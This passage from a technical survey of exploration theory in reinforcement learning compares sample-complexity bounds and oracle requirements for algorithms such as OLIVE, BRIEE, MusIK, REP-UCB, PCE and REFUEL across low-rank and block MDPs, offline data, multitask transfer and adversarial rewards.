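MusIK provides a useful check, because it also does without Υ. Its S is 30 here, three states at each of ten steps, so its bound is about

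5·10²⁹ · (270,000 + log|Φ|).

For a network with a million parameters, where log|Φ| is about 22 million, MusIK's bound is roughly a twelfth of BRIEE's. It still exceeds REP-UCB's, with d = 30, by a factor of about 7·10¹⁴ times the same ratio of logarithms. Entering S = 3 by mistake makes the bound at least 10¹² times too small. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001, BRIEE's disadvantage against REP-UCB grows by another factor of 10,000, while MusIK's stays the same. So avoiding a model does not in general require the slower 1/ε⁴ rate in BRIEE's guarantee.

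### OLIVE and Bellman rank

An older algorithm, OLIVE, suggests that the remaining factors are also avoidable. Jiang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*. OLIVE is computationally intractable. It starts with a class of candidates for the optimal action-value function and eliminates those that contradict the data.

The test uses the *average Bellman error*. Suppose the agent follows a policy π until step h and then takes the action that candidate g rates highest. The error of g is

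𝓔_h(π,g) = E[g(x_h,a_h) - r_h - max_a g(x_{h+1},a)].

It is zero for the true optimal action-values, whatever π is. Because the error is not squared, the agent can estimate it from single transitions and avoids MOFFLE's double-sampling problem. Each round of OLIVE has three parts:

1. Among the remaining candidates, the learner picks the f that predicts the highest value at the start of the episode. The agent then follows π_f, the policy that always takes the action f rates highest.
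2. If the policy earns about as much as f predicted, the learner stops and returns it. The true optimal function is still among the candidates and predicts no more than f does, so π_f is nearly optimal.
3. Otherwise, the learner finds a step h at which f has a large average error under π_f. The agent follows π_f to step h many times and takes a random action there. With these data, reweighted for each candidate's preferred actions, the learner estimates the error of every candidate and eliminates all those for which it is too large.

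Part 3 always finds such a step because the gap between the predicted and the actual value equals the sum of the average errors along the policy's path. If f predicts 0.9 and the policy earns 0.2 over ten steps, the average error is at least 0.07 at one of those steps. The same data may also rule out thousands of candidates whose policies the agent has never followed.

The *Bellman rank* limits the number of rounds. For each step, write the errors 𝓔_h(π,g) in a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices. In a low-rank MDP it is at most d, by the identity behind the one-step-back inequality:

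𝓔_h(π,g) = ⟨E_π[φ*(x_{h-1},a_{h-1})], w_g⟩,

where w_g does not depend on π. Without sampling noise, every remaining candidate has zero error under all policies tested so far at step h. If f now has a non-zero error under π_f, the average features of π_f cannot be a linear combination of those of the earlier policies. This can happen at most d times per step, so dH eliminations are enough, or 30 in the example.

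With noise, the number of rounds grows only by a logarithmic factor, and each round needs about dH²A/ε² episodes times the logarithm of the number of candidates. The total is of order d²H³A/ε² times that logarithm when the total reward is at most 1. To allow for the search over weight vectors, Modi and colleagues add a factor of d, Zhang and colleagues add SA, and Uehara and colleagues add nothing.

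In Zhang and colleagues' version, OLIVE's bound for the example is 2.7·10⁸·log|Φ|. This is far below the bounds for BRIEE and MusIK, and also below REP-UCB's for d = 30, although OLIVE uses no Υ. The large bounds of the efficient model-free methods therefore come from the techniques that make computation feasible, or from the proofs, rather than from a lack of information in Φ.

### Witness rank and an exponential gap

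Sun and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to models in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*. The learner picks the model with the highest optimal value and follows that model's best policy. If the reward is lower than predicted, the learner eliminates every model that predicts the next observations badly on the new data. It measures a model's error by finding, within a class of test functions, the one whose average differs most between the model's predictions and the real data.

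These discrepancies also form a matrix, with a row for each policy and a column for each model. The *witness rank* is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries lie between the Bellman errors, up to a constant factor, and the discrepancies. The matrix of Bellman errors qualifies, so the witness rank never exceeds the Bellman rank of the action-values that the models imply. For low-rank MDPs with rewards of up to 1 per step, Modi and colleagues list a bound of d³AH⁵/ε² for both algorithms, except that OLIVE's also has log|Φ| and the model-based algorithm's has log(|Φ||Υ|).

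In other environments, however, a model can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. In a factored MDP, the state consists of many variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few of them. Sun and colleagues construct a family of factored MDPs in which their model-based algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in H, while any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H.

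A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the agent enters a secret code of H binary digits, one per step, and the state records the digits so far. At the end, H lamps show which digits were correct, but the agent gets a reward only if all were correct. An agent that models each lamp separately can work out the code after one episode. Sun and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it uses the state only through the values that the candidate functions assign to it. Every candidate gives the final state a value of 1 if all lamps are on and 0 otherwise, so such an algorithm learns only whether the whole code was right. With twenty digits, it needs about half a million attempts on average.

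This gap does not apply to the environments in the table. The final transition in the example leads from 2^H different codes to 2^H different lamp patterns, so its rank is 2^H. When the rank is small, OLIVE needs only polynomially many episodes, and it is model-free even in the strict sense of Sun and colleagues. BRIEE and MusIK are not model-free in that sense, because they apply decoders to the observation itself.

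The block-MDP bounds become very large when the latent state consists of many parts. A robot that operates twenty independent on-off switches faces about a million latent states, and every block-MDP bound in the table grows at least with the square of that number. A model class that describes each switch separately could avoid this growth, but none of the bounds uses that structure.

### How far the bounds could fall

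The known upper bounds are well above Cheng and colleagues' lower bound of HdA/ε². For d = 3, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 30,000 episodes, ignoring constants. RAFFLE's bound, on the same reward scale, is about 1.7·10⁸, larger by a factor of H²d(d²+A) = 5,700. OLIVE's bound, with Modi and colleagues' extra factor of d, is larger than the lower bound by d²H² = 900 times a logarithm. Both OLIVE's bound and the lower bound grow linearly with A, so the open question for computationally inefficient algorithms is how the number of samples must depend on d and H. The efficient model-based algorithms may need a higher power of A, as suggested by the A² in REP-UCB's bound.

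The factor A appears because an agent that doesn't know φ may have to try every action. With 1,000 actions and d = 5, an agent that knows φ needs to try at most five in each state, chosen so that their features span those of all the others.

Modi and colleagues point out that one can join all candidate feature maps into a single long vector and run LSVI-UCB on it, which avoids the dependence on A. The transitions are linear in this vector because it contains the true features. But its dimension is d|Φ|, so the number of episodes grows with |Φ|³ instead of log|Φ|. With d = 5 and only 1,000 candidates, the factor d³ in the bound becomes 5,000³, or about 10¹¹.

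Even though only d of the coordinates matter, no method can exploit this sparsity to achieve a logarithmic dependence on both the dimension and the number of actions, according to earlier lower bounds that Modi and colleagues cite.

Huang and colleagues cite an actor-critic method by Tan and colleagues (2025) whose bound appears to contradict this, because it has no factor of A. The method needs about (dH⁵ + dH⁴·log|Θ|)/ε² episodes, where Θ is the function class and d is the Bellman eluder dimension, a different measure of complexity. If the bound applies to Cheng and colleagues' hard examples, this dimension must grow with the number of actions.

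### When the learner has only a policy class

All of these results rely on a class of features, models or value functions. An agent with only a policy class Π has two obvious options. It can try every policy, which takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, or it can act at random and evaluate each policy on the episodes where the random actions match the policy's choices, which takes about A^H·log|Π|/ε² episodes.

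Dann and colleagues' extrapolation method for low-rank MDPs, described earlier, replaces A^H with A^(3d)·(H/d)^(4d). For d = 3, A = 10 and H = 100, this reduces 10¹⁰⁰ to about 2·10²⁷, but for H = 10 it increases 10¹⁰ to about 2·10¹⁵. With d = 20 and H = 200, their lower bound for any method is of order 10¹⁰/ε².

Uehara and colleagues note that this does not conflict with REP-UCB's polynomial bound, because REP-UCB also has classes that describe the transitions. Unlike a decoder, a policy does not specify which images share a latent state, because it may recommend the same action for images from different states.

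Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari show that in block MDPs, better access to the environment can replace this information. The agent must be able both to return to states it has seen and to restart from a distribution that covers the state space well. They prove that neither ability is enough alone. Their algorithm builds a small tabular MDP that reproduces the values of all policies in Π, without using a class of decoders or value functions.

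They also show that policy search by dynamic programming, which HOMER uses to train its policies, can fail without policy completeness, even with a good starting distribution. HOMER's assumption about Π therefore matters for the algorithm itself, not only for its proof.

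## Which supervised learning problems are enough

The bounds in the last section count episodes and leave out computing time. Almost all of the algorithms are oracle-efficient, but how much this promises depends on the oracle. If "find the policy that explores best" counted as one operation, exploration would be trivial. The algorithms described so far make quite different demands:

| Algorithm | What its oracles have to do |
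|---|---|
| FLAMBE, REP-UCB, RAFFLE | Find the pair in Φ × Υ with the highest likelihood, then plan in the fitted model (FLAMBE also needs samples from it) |
| Opt-AC | Find the pair in Φ × Υ with the highest likelihood, then evaluate policies in the fitted model |
| MOFFLE, BRIEE, VoX | Find features in Φ that do well against the worst discriminator (min-max) |
| HOMER | Predict from two observations and an action whether a transition is real; find the policy with the lowest average cost, given a cost for every action |
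| MusIK | Predict an earlier action and a policy number from two observations, using a decoder in Φ |
| OLIVE | Find the most optimistic value function and policy that satisfy all constraints from earlier data |

The prediction tasks in HOMER and MusIK resemble ordinary neural network training. A min-max problem is less familiar, because computing the loss of each feature map requires a search.

In online learning, the choice of oracle is simple because an algorithm that optimises online can also solve the offline version of the problem, so an oracle for the offline version assumes nothing extra. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, note that reinforcement learning has no standard choice of oracle. Researchers have mostly used oracle-efficiency to separate reasonable algorithms from those that try every candidate. Rohatgi and Foster instead look for the weakest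 oracle that is enough.

An oracle's strength depends on which data it must fit and which functions it may return. An optimisation oracle must find the best fit to any dataset, even one that no candidate explains, whereas a learning oracle only has to succeed on random data that some candidate explains. A *proper* oracle must return a member of the class, such as a decoder in Φ, whereas an *improper* one may return any function that predicts well. Proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, but theorists think improper learning is unlikely to be NP-hard. Among earlier algorithms for block MDPs, only HOMER can use an improper oracle.

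### Why OLIVE is intractable

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) considers algorithms that can call three oracles: cost-sensitive classification over policies, linear programming over value functions, and least squares. It proves that, unless P = NP, no implementation of OLIVE with these oracles can run in polynomial time.

The proof uses tabular environments, where the agent sees the latent state directly and the policies and value functions are tables. All three oracles run in polynomial time here. Classification picks the action with the lowest loss in each state, least squares averages the labels in each state, and the linear program has one variable per state. But choosing OLIVE's next policy is still NP-hard, even given the exact value of every expectation. A polynomial number of oracle calls therefore can't be enough to choose it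 unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any other oracle that runs in polynomial time on tables.

The environment is not to blame, since dynamic programming solves tabular problems quickly. The trouble is OLIVE's search for the value function g and policy π that promise the most at the start of the episode, subject to a constraint for each earlier dataset:

average of 1{a = π(x)} · (g(x) - r - g(x')) = 0.

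Each constraint can mix many states, and π determines which transitions count toward it. OLIVE therefore has to choose values and actions jointly across states instead of handling one state at a time. Dann and colleagues cite this joint search as one cause of the intractability.

The paper's own algorithm, VALOR, separates the two choices, but it requires deterministic latent transitions. A given sequence of actions then always ends in the same latent state, so VALOR can explore the tree of sequences depth first. To avoid exploring the same state twice, it uses linear programming to find the highest and lowest average values that any remaining candidate value function assigns to the new observations. If these two values agree, VALOR goes no deeper. It needs on the order of S³H⁸A·log(|G||Π|/δ)/ε⁵ episodes, where G is the class of value functions. With random transitions, the agent may be unable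 to return to a latent state reliably, and constraints on average values can make it miss a valuable state.

### One-context and two-context regression

Rohatgi and Foster compare two kinds of regression. In *one-context regression*, the learner sees random observations x with labels y of 0 or 1, and the probability that y is 1 depends only on the latent state of x. In the two-room example, the label could be 1 if the robot found its charger within a minute, which happens with probability 0.9 from room 1 and 0.2 from room 2. The learner has to predict about 0.9 for images of room 1 and about 0.2 for images of room 2. Many quantities used in planning have this form.

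In *two-context regression*, each label comes with two observations, and its probability depends on both of their latent states. The observations may be related only through these states. For example, suppose two images each show one of two rooms, and y is 1 with probability 0.9 if they show the same room and 0.1 otherwise. If the images are independent and the rooms are equally common, neither image alone helps predict y, because y is 1 half of the time whatever that image shows. HOMER's test for imposters is a two-context regression problem.

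With unlimited computing time, a learner needs little data for one-context regression, because it can always achieve a mean squared error of order (S + log(|Φ|/δ))/n. The remaining questions are whether it can achieve this error quickly and whether doing so is enough for exploration.

One-context regression is necessary, because an algorithm that can explore every block MDP with decoders in Φ can also be used to solve regression problems. Each regression problem can be turned into a block MDP in which the agent sees an image x with label y and chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its action. The agent then moves to a success state with probability 1-(a-y)² and to a failure state otherwise, so the policy that succeeds most often is the best predictor. For example, if y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the agent succeeds 91% of the time with a = 0.9, but only 90% of the time with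 a = 1.

The converse is false. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there is a class of decoders for which no efficient algorithm can explore by calling one-context regression. One-context regression is enough in special cases, such as deterministic latent transitions or a horizon of one.

### Exploring with two-context regression

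Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is enough for reward-free exploration in any block MDP. Their algorithm, PCE, follows a version of HOMER that has no bottleneck. Given covers for steps 1 to h, it finds one for step h+1 as follows:

1. For each action, the agent uses two-context regression to tell real pairs of consecutive observations from imposters, as in HOMER.
2. It picks a set of reference observations at step h. To compare two observations at step h+1, it pairs each of them with every reference observation and action and takes the largest difference between the predictions.
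3. It samples many observations at step h+1. Whenever one differs clearly from all earlier targets, it becomes a new target, and the agent trains a policy whose reward is highest for observations that resemble it.

The policy training needs only one-context regression, which any algorithm for two-context regression can also solve. As in HOMER, two latent states can have the same target only if they are almost backward inseparable.

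HOMER's guarantee requires reachability. PCE removes this assumption by repeating the whole procedure SH times. In each round, half of the data come from the current covers and half from policies found in earlier rounds. For the proof, Rohatgi and Foster send the agent to a dead end whenever it would enter a state that no policy reaches often. This argument could fail in a round if the new policies visit such a state fairly often, because the covers may have collected too little data about it. But later rounds also collect data with these policies, which gives them enough data about that state. The failure can therefore happen at most once for each latent state at each step after the first, so at least one round avoids it. PCE returns the covers from all rounds, up to S²H² policies in total.

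For every latent state, some policy in this set reaches it with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial but far from practical. PCE sets the tolerance for comparing observations to the sixteenth root of the regression's mean squared error, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires an error of 10^-16.

### Why exploration requires two-context regression

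Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, that any algorithm for this kind of exploration can solve two-context regression. They cannot prove this just by showing the agent the two images in turn and then asking for a prediction, because the label depends on both images, and in an MDP the outcome may depend only on the current observation and action.

In their reduction, the agent sees x₁ and then chooses a number a as its prediction of y. With probability 1-(a-y)² it next sees x₂, and otherwise it sees a special failure state. This is a valid block MDP with two steps. To reach room 1 as often as possible at the second step, the agent must predict y from x₁ as well as it can, assuming that x₂ will show room 1.

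If labels are usually 1 for images of the same room, the best policy for reaching room 1 outputs 0.9 when x₁ shows room 1 and 0.1 when it shows room 2. The best policy for reaching room 2 swaps these two outputs. A reward-free algorithm has to return both policies, or ones that do about as well.

To predict the label of a new pair, the learner must choose a policy without observing which room x₂ shows. It therefore estimates each policy's squared error as a function of x₂ alone, which is a one-context regression. Suppose x₁ shows room 2 and x₂ shows room 1. When x₂ shows room 1, the policy for reaching room 1 has an average squared error of 0.09, and the other policy has 0.73. The learner chooses the policy for room 1, which gives the correct prediction of 0.1.

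The proof needs a *regularity condition* to ensure that the failure state is not confused with any image. This condition requires two latent states, each with a single observation that every decoder in Φ recognises. One can add two such states to any class, much as one could add a blank screen and a test pattern to the robot's images.

Under this condition, two-context regression is a minimal oracle for reward-free exploration in block MDPs, because any other sufficient oracle can be used to solve it. However, the theorem requires policies that reach each latent state with nearly the highest possible probability. It does not cover MusIK's weaker guarantee, which is a quarter of the highest possible probability, or the goal of maximising a single reward. Rohatgi and Foster know of no simpler algorithm for these weaker goals but leave open whether one exists. The proof would have to change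 to cover them, because they are hard only when the horizon grows, and it is unclear how to turn pairs of images into a long episode.

### What resets change

Rohatgi and Foster prove that one-context regression is enough for reward-free exploration if the agent can also return to any observation it has already seen and try another action there, as in many simulators.

Their algorithm, PCR, differs from PCE only in how it compares observations. It stores m reference observations x₁, ..., x_m at step h. It repeatedly picks one of them and an action at random, resets the environment to that observation, takes the action and records the next observation x'. For each reference observation x_i and action a, it then fits a regression that predicts from x' alone whether x' came from x_i and a. If z_i is the latent state of x_i and z' that of x', the correct answer is

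T(z'|z_i,a) / Σ_{j,ã} T(z'|z_j,ã),

which depends on x' only through z'. Because x_i is the same for all data in this regression, the learner needs only one context.

With one reference image from each of the two rooms, the four answers for an image form the backward probability vector that PCID estimates. But PCID has to label each earlier image with a decoded state, which can be wrong. PCR avoids these errors by using the number of the reference image as the label. It needs resets so that the agent can collect many transitions from the same image.

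Together with the result of Golowich and colleagues, this shows that resets make exploration computationally easier for some classes of decoders, if the cryptographic assumption is correct. It is not quite settled that one-context regression is minimal here, because Rohatgi and Foster prove only that an agent with resets must be able to solve its noiseless version. Noise is believed to make some problems much harder to learn, though often it makes little difference.

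### Why low-rank MDPs are harder

In the low-rank MDP version of one-context regression, the average label given (x,a) is ⟨φ*(x,a),θ⟩ for some unknown θ. An oracle for this problem is enough to optimise a reward once the agent has a policy cover. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the oracle is not enough for finding the cover, even with resets.

In Rohatgi and Foster's counterexample, each observation is a vector of n numbers, and a hyperplane through the origin divides these vectors into two latent states. As in a block MDP, the latent state and the action determine the distribution of the next observation. But the latent states need not have fixed emission distributions, so each combination of latent state and action can have any distribution over next observations. Rohatgi and Foster call this a generalized block MDP. Its rank is at most 2A, and one-context regression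 takes polynomial time for this class.

The environment resembles a combination lock. Each step has a secret correct action and a secret direction. The direction determines two distributions over vectors, which a hyperplane separates almost perfectly. The next observation comes from one of these distributions, depending on the agent's latent state and whether its action is correct. A learner that does not know the direction cannot efficiently distinguish either distribution from the same background noise. The agent therefore gets no usable signal about which actions are correct, although any good policy cover would reveal them.

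This relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors being hard, which follows from the assumption that finding short vectors in lattices is hard. The difficulty is purely computational, because an agent with unlimited computing time could explore these environments from a polynomial amount of data.

The example also shows that assuming an oracle can hide a hard computation. VoX explores every low-rank MDP in polynomial time if we don't count the time its min-max oracle takes. If the lattice assumption is correct, that oracle has no efficient implementation for these environments.

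PCR fails here because the probability that x' came from a given x_i and a depends on more than the latent state of x'. This probability is a ratio of transition probabilities, and contrastive methods need a second function class for ratios of this kind. Rohatgi and Foster suggest extending their theory with regression oracles for such ratios.

They leave open whether the analogue of two-context regression is also insufficient for low-rank MDPs without resets, though they see weak evidence that it is. If it were sufficient, their example would probably imply that learning the intersection of two halfspaces is cryptographically hard, which currently seems out of reach to prove. They also ask whether an algorithm for low-rank MDPs could avoid min-max optimisation. Opt-AC, which came later, only minimises losses, but it needs the class Υ, so it does not resolve the question for an agent that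 has only Φ.

### Seeing the latent states during training

In a simulator, the learner can often observe the latent state during training, even if the final policy will see only images. *To Distill or Decide?* notes that one-context regression is then enough for block MDPs. It credits Cai and colleagues (2024) with the observation and a proof for a slightly different oracle.

The agent can first explore and plan on the S latent states with a tabular algorithm. It then collects images paired with their latent states and learns the decoder from them, for example by fitting a separate regression for each latent state to predict whether an image shows that state. The final policy decodes each image and takes the tabular policy's action for the decoded state.

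In the combination lock, this removes the circular dependence between decoding and exploring. It also avoids the cryptographic obstacle for block MDPs, because the learner no longer has to infer the labels from the agent's behaviour. The decoder is accurate only on average over the images in the data, so the data have to include the states that the final policy visits, which a tabular algorithm can ensure.

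### Planning inside a learned model

Model-based algorithms have a further computational problem, since they must plan in every model they fit. Huang and colleagues compare three such tasks by the number of regressions that the best-known method needs and the excess loss that each regression may have:

| Task | Regressions | Allowed excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation: action-values of a given policy | 1 | ε²/H |
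| Policy planning: optimal action-values | H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) |
| Constrained planning: highest optimal action-values among all models that fit the data | 2^(d²)·H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) |

The table omits logarithmic factors, including one in the exponent d². The learner draws state-action pairs from a distribution ρ, and the results only have to be accurate on average over ρ. The constant C limits how much more often a state-action pair can occur one step later, after a random action, than under ρ itself.

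Policy evaluation is easy because the learner can simulate the policy to the end of the episode and use the total reward as the label. The average label is the action-value, so one regression is enough, and the learner does not need C.

For policy planning, Huang and colleagues work backwards from the last step. The label for (x,a) is the highest estimated action-value in the next state. The maximum may pick the action with the largest error, which can be A times the average error, and the next states may be up to C times rarer under ρ. If each regression adds an error of α, the average error δ_h at step h satisfies

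δ_h ≤ α + A·C·δ_{h+1}.

The errors can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps. For A = 4, C = 2, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess loss is about 4·10^-19, compared with 0.001 for policy evaluation.

For constrained planning, they run this procedure on a fine grid of models. With 2d² numbers per model, d = 5 and ten values per number already give 10^50 models. Huang and colleagues assign MOFFLE and SpanRL to this category, which seems wrong because neither algorithm searches a set of models. The difficult step in both is the min-max search for features.

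Huang and colleagues state that all these figures are upper bounds and better methods may exist. The exponential requirement for policy planning also appears to contradict the FLAMBE and REP-UCB papers, which treat planning in a known low-rank model as polynomial. LSVI-UCB needs about d³H⁴/ε² simulated episodes for this planning, or 1.25·10⁸ for d = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

The two claims rest on different assumptions. LSVI-UCB searches for a policy that does well from the start of the episode, while Huang and colleagues want accurate action-values over all of ρ. LSVI-UCB also explores inside the model, so it can collect simulated data wherever its estimates are uncertain, whereas ρ is fixed in advance. LSVI-UCB uses the linear structure to bound the error for each feature vector separately. Huang and colleagues also fit linear functions, but their proof uses only the average error of these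 functions.

This last difference alone removes the exponential growth. The error that each regression adds is linear in φ̂. Suppose ρ covers the feature directions so evenly that φ̂ᵀM⁻¹φ̂ is at most d for every state-action pair, where M is the average of φ̂φ̂ᵀ under ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average squared error of α² then implies an error of at most √d·α for every pair. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase an error bound that holds for all of them, so the errors add up to at most H√d·α. For d = 5 and the same H and ε, an excess loss of 2·10^-5 is enough. A classical result on the design of experiments shows that such a distribution exists under mild conditions, but it may be hard to find when the states are images.

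Opt-AC avoids the exponential growth in another way. Its backward pass also finds a good policy in the learned model, with at most H(H-1)/2 regressions per round. For each policy evaluation, the learner simulates the policy from ρ and fits each later step on the states the policy reaches, so the errors add up instead of multiplying. With the same numbers, the allowed excess loss is about 10^-9. Here C instead compares ρ directly with the states that the optimal policy visits in the learned model. If ρ covers those states well, planning with regression is polynomial too. The exponential figure therefore comes from combining average errors with an arbitrary ρ, and is not evidence that planning in a known low-rank model is inherently hard.

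## Fixed datasets, several tasks, constraints and changing rewards

So far the agent has collected its own data, mostly for a single task with a fixed reward. Maximum likelihood also works on transitions from an existing dataset or from several tasks at once, and the agent can use the fitted model when rewards and safety limits vary. But the model's errors are small only on average over the data, so each extension needs some assumption about coverage.

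### Learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose the learner has n recorded transitions from a single behaviour policy π_b and cannot collect more. REP-LCB, the offline companion of REP-UCB by Uehara and colleagues, has three steps:

1. It fits φ̂ and μ̂ to the records by maximum likelihood, once.
2. It computes REP-UCB's bonus b̂ from the recorded pairs, to use as a penalty.
3. It returns the policy with the highest value in the learned model when the reward is r - b̂.

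An exploring agent benefits from visiting states where its model is uncertain, because it learns from them. A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect new data to correct its mistakes, so it avoids those states. The proof follows REP-UCB's with the signs reversed. For every policy, the penalised value in the model exceeds the true value by at most a term of order 1/√n. The returned policy has the highest penalised value, so it is worse than any other policy π by at most that term plus the amount by which the learner underestimates π.

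The underestimate depends on how well the data cover π. Uehara and colleagues measure this with the relative condition number in the true features,

C_π = max over vectors v of E_π[⟨v,φ\*⟩²] / E_ρ[⟨v,φ\*⟩²],

where ρ is the distribution of the recorded pairs. C_π is large if π often produces features in a direction that the data rarely contain. An older measure is the density ratio, the largest value of d^π(x,a)/ρ(x,a). For one-hot features in a tabular environment the two are equal, and in general C_π is never the larger one.

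As a two-dimensional example, take 10,000 actions whose features are the same in every state. About half have features (1,0), the others have (0,1), and one special action has (1/2,1/2). The behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random, and π always takes the special action. Both policies have average features (1/2,1/2), so they visit states with the same frequencies. The density ratio is 10,000, because only one record in 10,000 contains the special action. But C_π is about 1, because the records of the other actions cover both feature directions. For every v, E_ρ[⟨v,φ\*⟩²] is about half the squared length of v, and E_π[⟨v,φ\*⟩²] is at most half of it.

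Let ω be the largest value of 1/π_b(a|x) over all states and actions. REP-LCB's theorem states that with high probability, for every policy π at once,

V^π - V^π̂ ≤ c·√(d⁴ω²C_π·log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / ((1-γ)⁴n)),

where π̂ is the returned policy and c is a constant. The comparison includes policies that remember the whole history. If the data cover the optimal policy, π̂ is nearly optimal, even if they cover few others.

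In the example, however, ω is 10,000, so ω²C_π is about 10⁸. If the behaviour policy had never taken the special action, C_π would still be about 1, but ω would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The ω factor comes from the one-step-back inequality, where π may take an action up to ω times as often as π_b does. A small C_π therefore helps in this bound only when the two policies differ in the states they visit, not just in their actions. Assuming a finite ω is not mild for logs of a nearly deterministic controller, although Uehara and colleagues call it mild because it does not involve the transitions.

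### Several tasks with the same features

Now suppose the learner faces M source tasks that share φ\* but have different functions μ_1, ..., μ_M. Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, propose REFUEL, which fits one φ̂ and M functions μ̂_k together by maximising the joint likelihood of all the data. With n transitions per task, the average squared error per task is then of order

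(log|Φ|/M + log|Υ|) / n.

Data from all the tasks helps to learn the shared φ, but each task's μ must be learned from that task's data alone. If log|Φ| is 22 million and log|Υ| is 2 million, the numerator falls from 24 million for a single task to 4.2 million per task for ten.

REFUEL explores without a reward and chooses the exploration policies for all tasks jointly. Its accuracy guarantee is an average over the tasks, so one task out of ten can have an error ten times the target. Per task it needs on the order of

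(H³d²A²/M + H³d⁴A + H⁵dA² + H⁵d³A + H⁵A³/(dM)) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithms. The middle terms do not shrink with M, because the matrix Σ̂ of each task has to match its expectation for every candidate φ separately.

Cheng, Feng and colleagues conclude that REFUEL beats separate learning once the number of tasks M is at least of order A/d⁵. For A = 10 and d = 5 that threshold is 0.003, so a single task already meets it, and much of the improvement over REP-UCB's bound must come from something other than sharing. With the same A and d and H = 10, the later single-task algorithm RAFFLE needs about 9·10⁶/ε² episodes, while REFUEL's bound stays above 1.8·10⁸/ε² however many tasks there are. Sharing does improve the likelihood fit, but the full sample bound no longer shows this gain.

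### When a new task needs no new features

The stronger reason to share features is a new target task. Suppose its transition law is a fixed combination of the source laws, P_target = Σ_k c_k·P_k. If the source models are accurate, then

P_target(x'|x,a) ≈ ⟨φ̂(x,a), Σ_k c_k·μ̂_k(x')⟩,

so the target is nearly a linear MDP in the features the agent already has. It does not need to know the coefficients c_k, because linear regression on target data finds whatever weights it needs.

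For this to hold in every state, Cheng, Feng and colleagues assume that in each source task one policy reaches every observation with some minimum density. They also assume that a model's error at any single state-action pair is at most a constant times its average error. If rewards are linear in d features and the remaining feature error is negligible, an agent that explores the target task then needs about H²d³/ε² episodes. This number doesn't depend on A or log|Φ|, apart from logarithmic factors.

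Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the coefficients to depend on the next state:

μ_target(x') = Σ_k α_k(x')·μ_k(x').

For example, suppose a robot trains in a building with two rooms, where all the walls are red in the first source task and blue in the second. In the target task, the left room is red and the right room is blue. A fixed mixture of the source tasks can't describe this because it would show both colours in both rooms. State-dependent coefficients can, by taking the images of the left room from the first task and those of the right room from the second.

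REPTRANSFER learns φ̂ from the source tasks, then runs LSVI-UCB on the target with φ̂ fixed. Over K target episodes its regret is of order ᾱH²√(d³K), where ᾱ measures the size of the coefficients. This is the regret of LSVI-UCB with the true features, multiplied by ᾱ. When the target is a mixture of source tasks, ᾱ is 1, but an image that appears in only one source and is 100 times as common in the target as in that source requires a coefficient of 100. The feature error has to be as small as 1/√K, so the number of source samples needed grows in proportion to K.

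The two colours also show how transfer can fail. In the red task, the learner may give the left room code 1 and the right room code 2. In the blue task, it may swap these codes. Each decoder is perfect for its own task, but in the target the red left room and the blue right room both have code 1, so the agent cannot tell them apart. Agarwal, Song and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any method that only runs episodes in the source tasks, there are block MDPs with identical latent dynamics where, with probability at least 1/2, every policy that relies on the learned features loses at least 1/2.

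REPTRANSFER avoids this with simulators that can start from any state. It takes a state-action pair from one task, draws the next state from a second task, takes a random action there, and draws the following state from a third. A red image of the left room becomes a starting point in the blue task, where it leads to the same next images as a blue image of the left room, so the joint fit must give both images equivalent features. The agent also needs a policy in each source task that covers all d directions of φ\*.

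Without such simulators, it is enough that the agent can reach every observation in every source task. Agarwal, Song and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most applications, because the bound then typically grows with the number of observations. The target task needs no new feature learning under three conditions: its μ lies in the span of the source tasks' μ, the source data cover all feature directions, and the features of different tasks are linked in some way. Sharing φ\* alone is not enough. *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* studies the same two stages with only logged data, first learning φ̂ from the source datasets and then planning on a target dataset.

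### Rewards that change in every episode

In an adversarial low-rank MDP, the transitions stay fixed, but an opponent chooses a new reward function for each episode. With full-information feedback, the agent sees the whole function after the episode. Its regret is how much less total reward it collects than the best fixed policy in hindsight. Planning for the latest reward function is a poor strategy because the opponent can always reward the actions that the agent is about to avoid.

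Policy optimisation changes the policy gradually instead. After episode k, the agent sets

π_{k+1}(a|x) ∝ exp(η · Σ_{i≤k} Q̂_i(x,a)),

where Q̂_i contains the action-values of its i-th policy under the i-th reward and η is a small step size. An action that has done well over many episodes becomes more likely, but one episode changes little. Computing Q̂_i requires the transitions, which the agent takes from a model fitted by maximum likelihood.

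POLO, from *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback*, was the first algorithm with sublinear regret in this setting. It improves the model and the policy during the same episodes, keeping the model fixed within each epoch and mixing exploratory behaviour into its policy. Its regret grows as K^(5/6), where K is the number of episodes. The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(dAK), so regret must grow with the number of actions A when the features are unknown.

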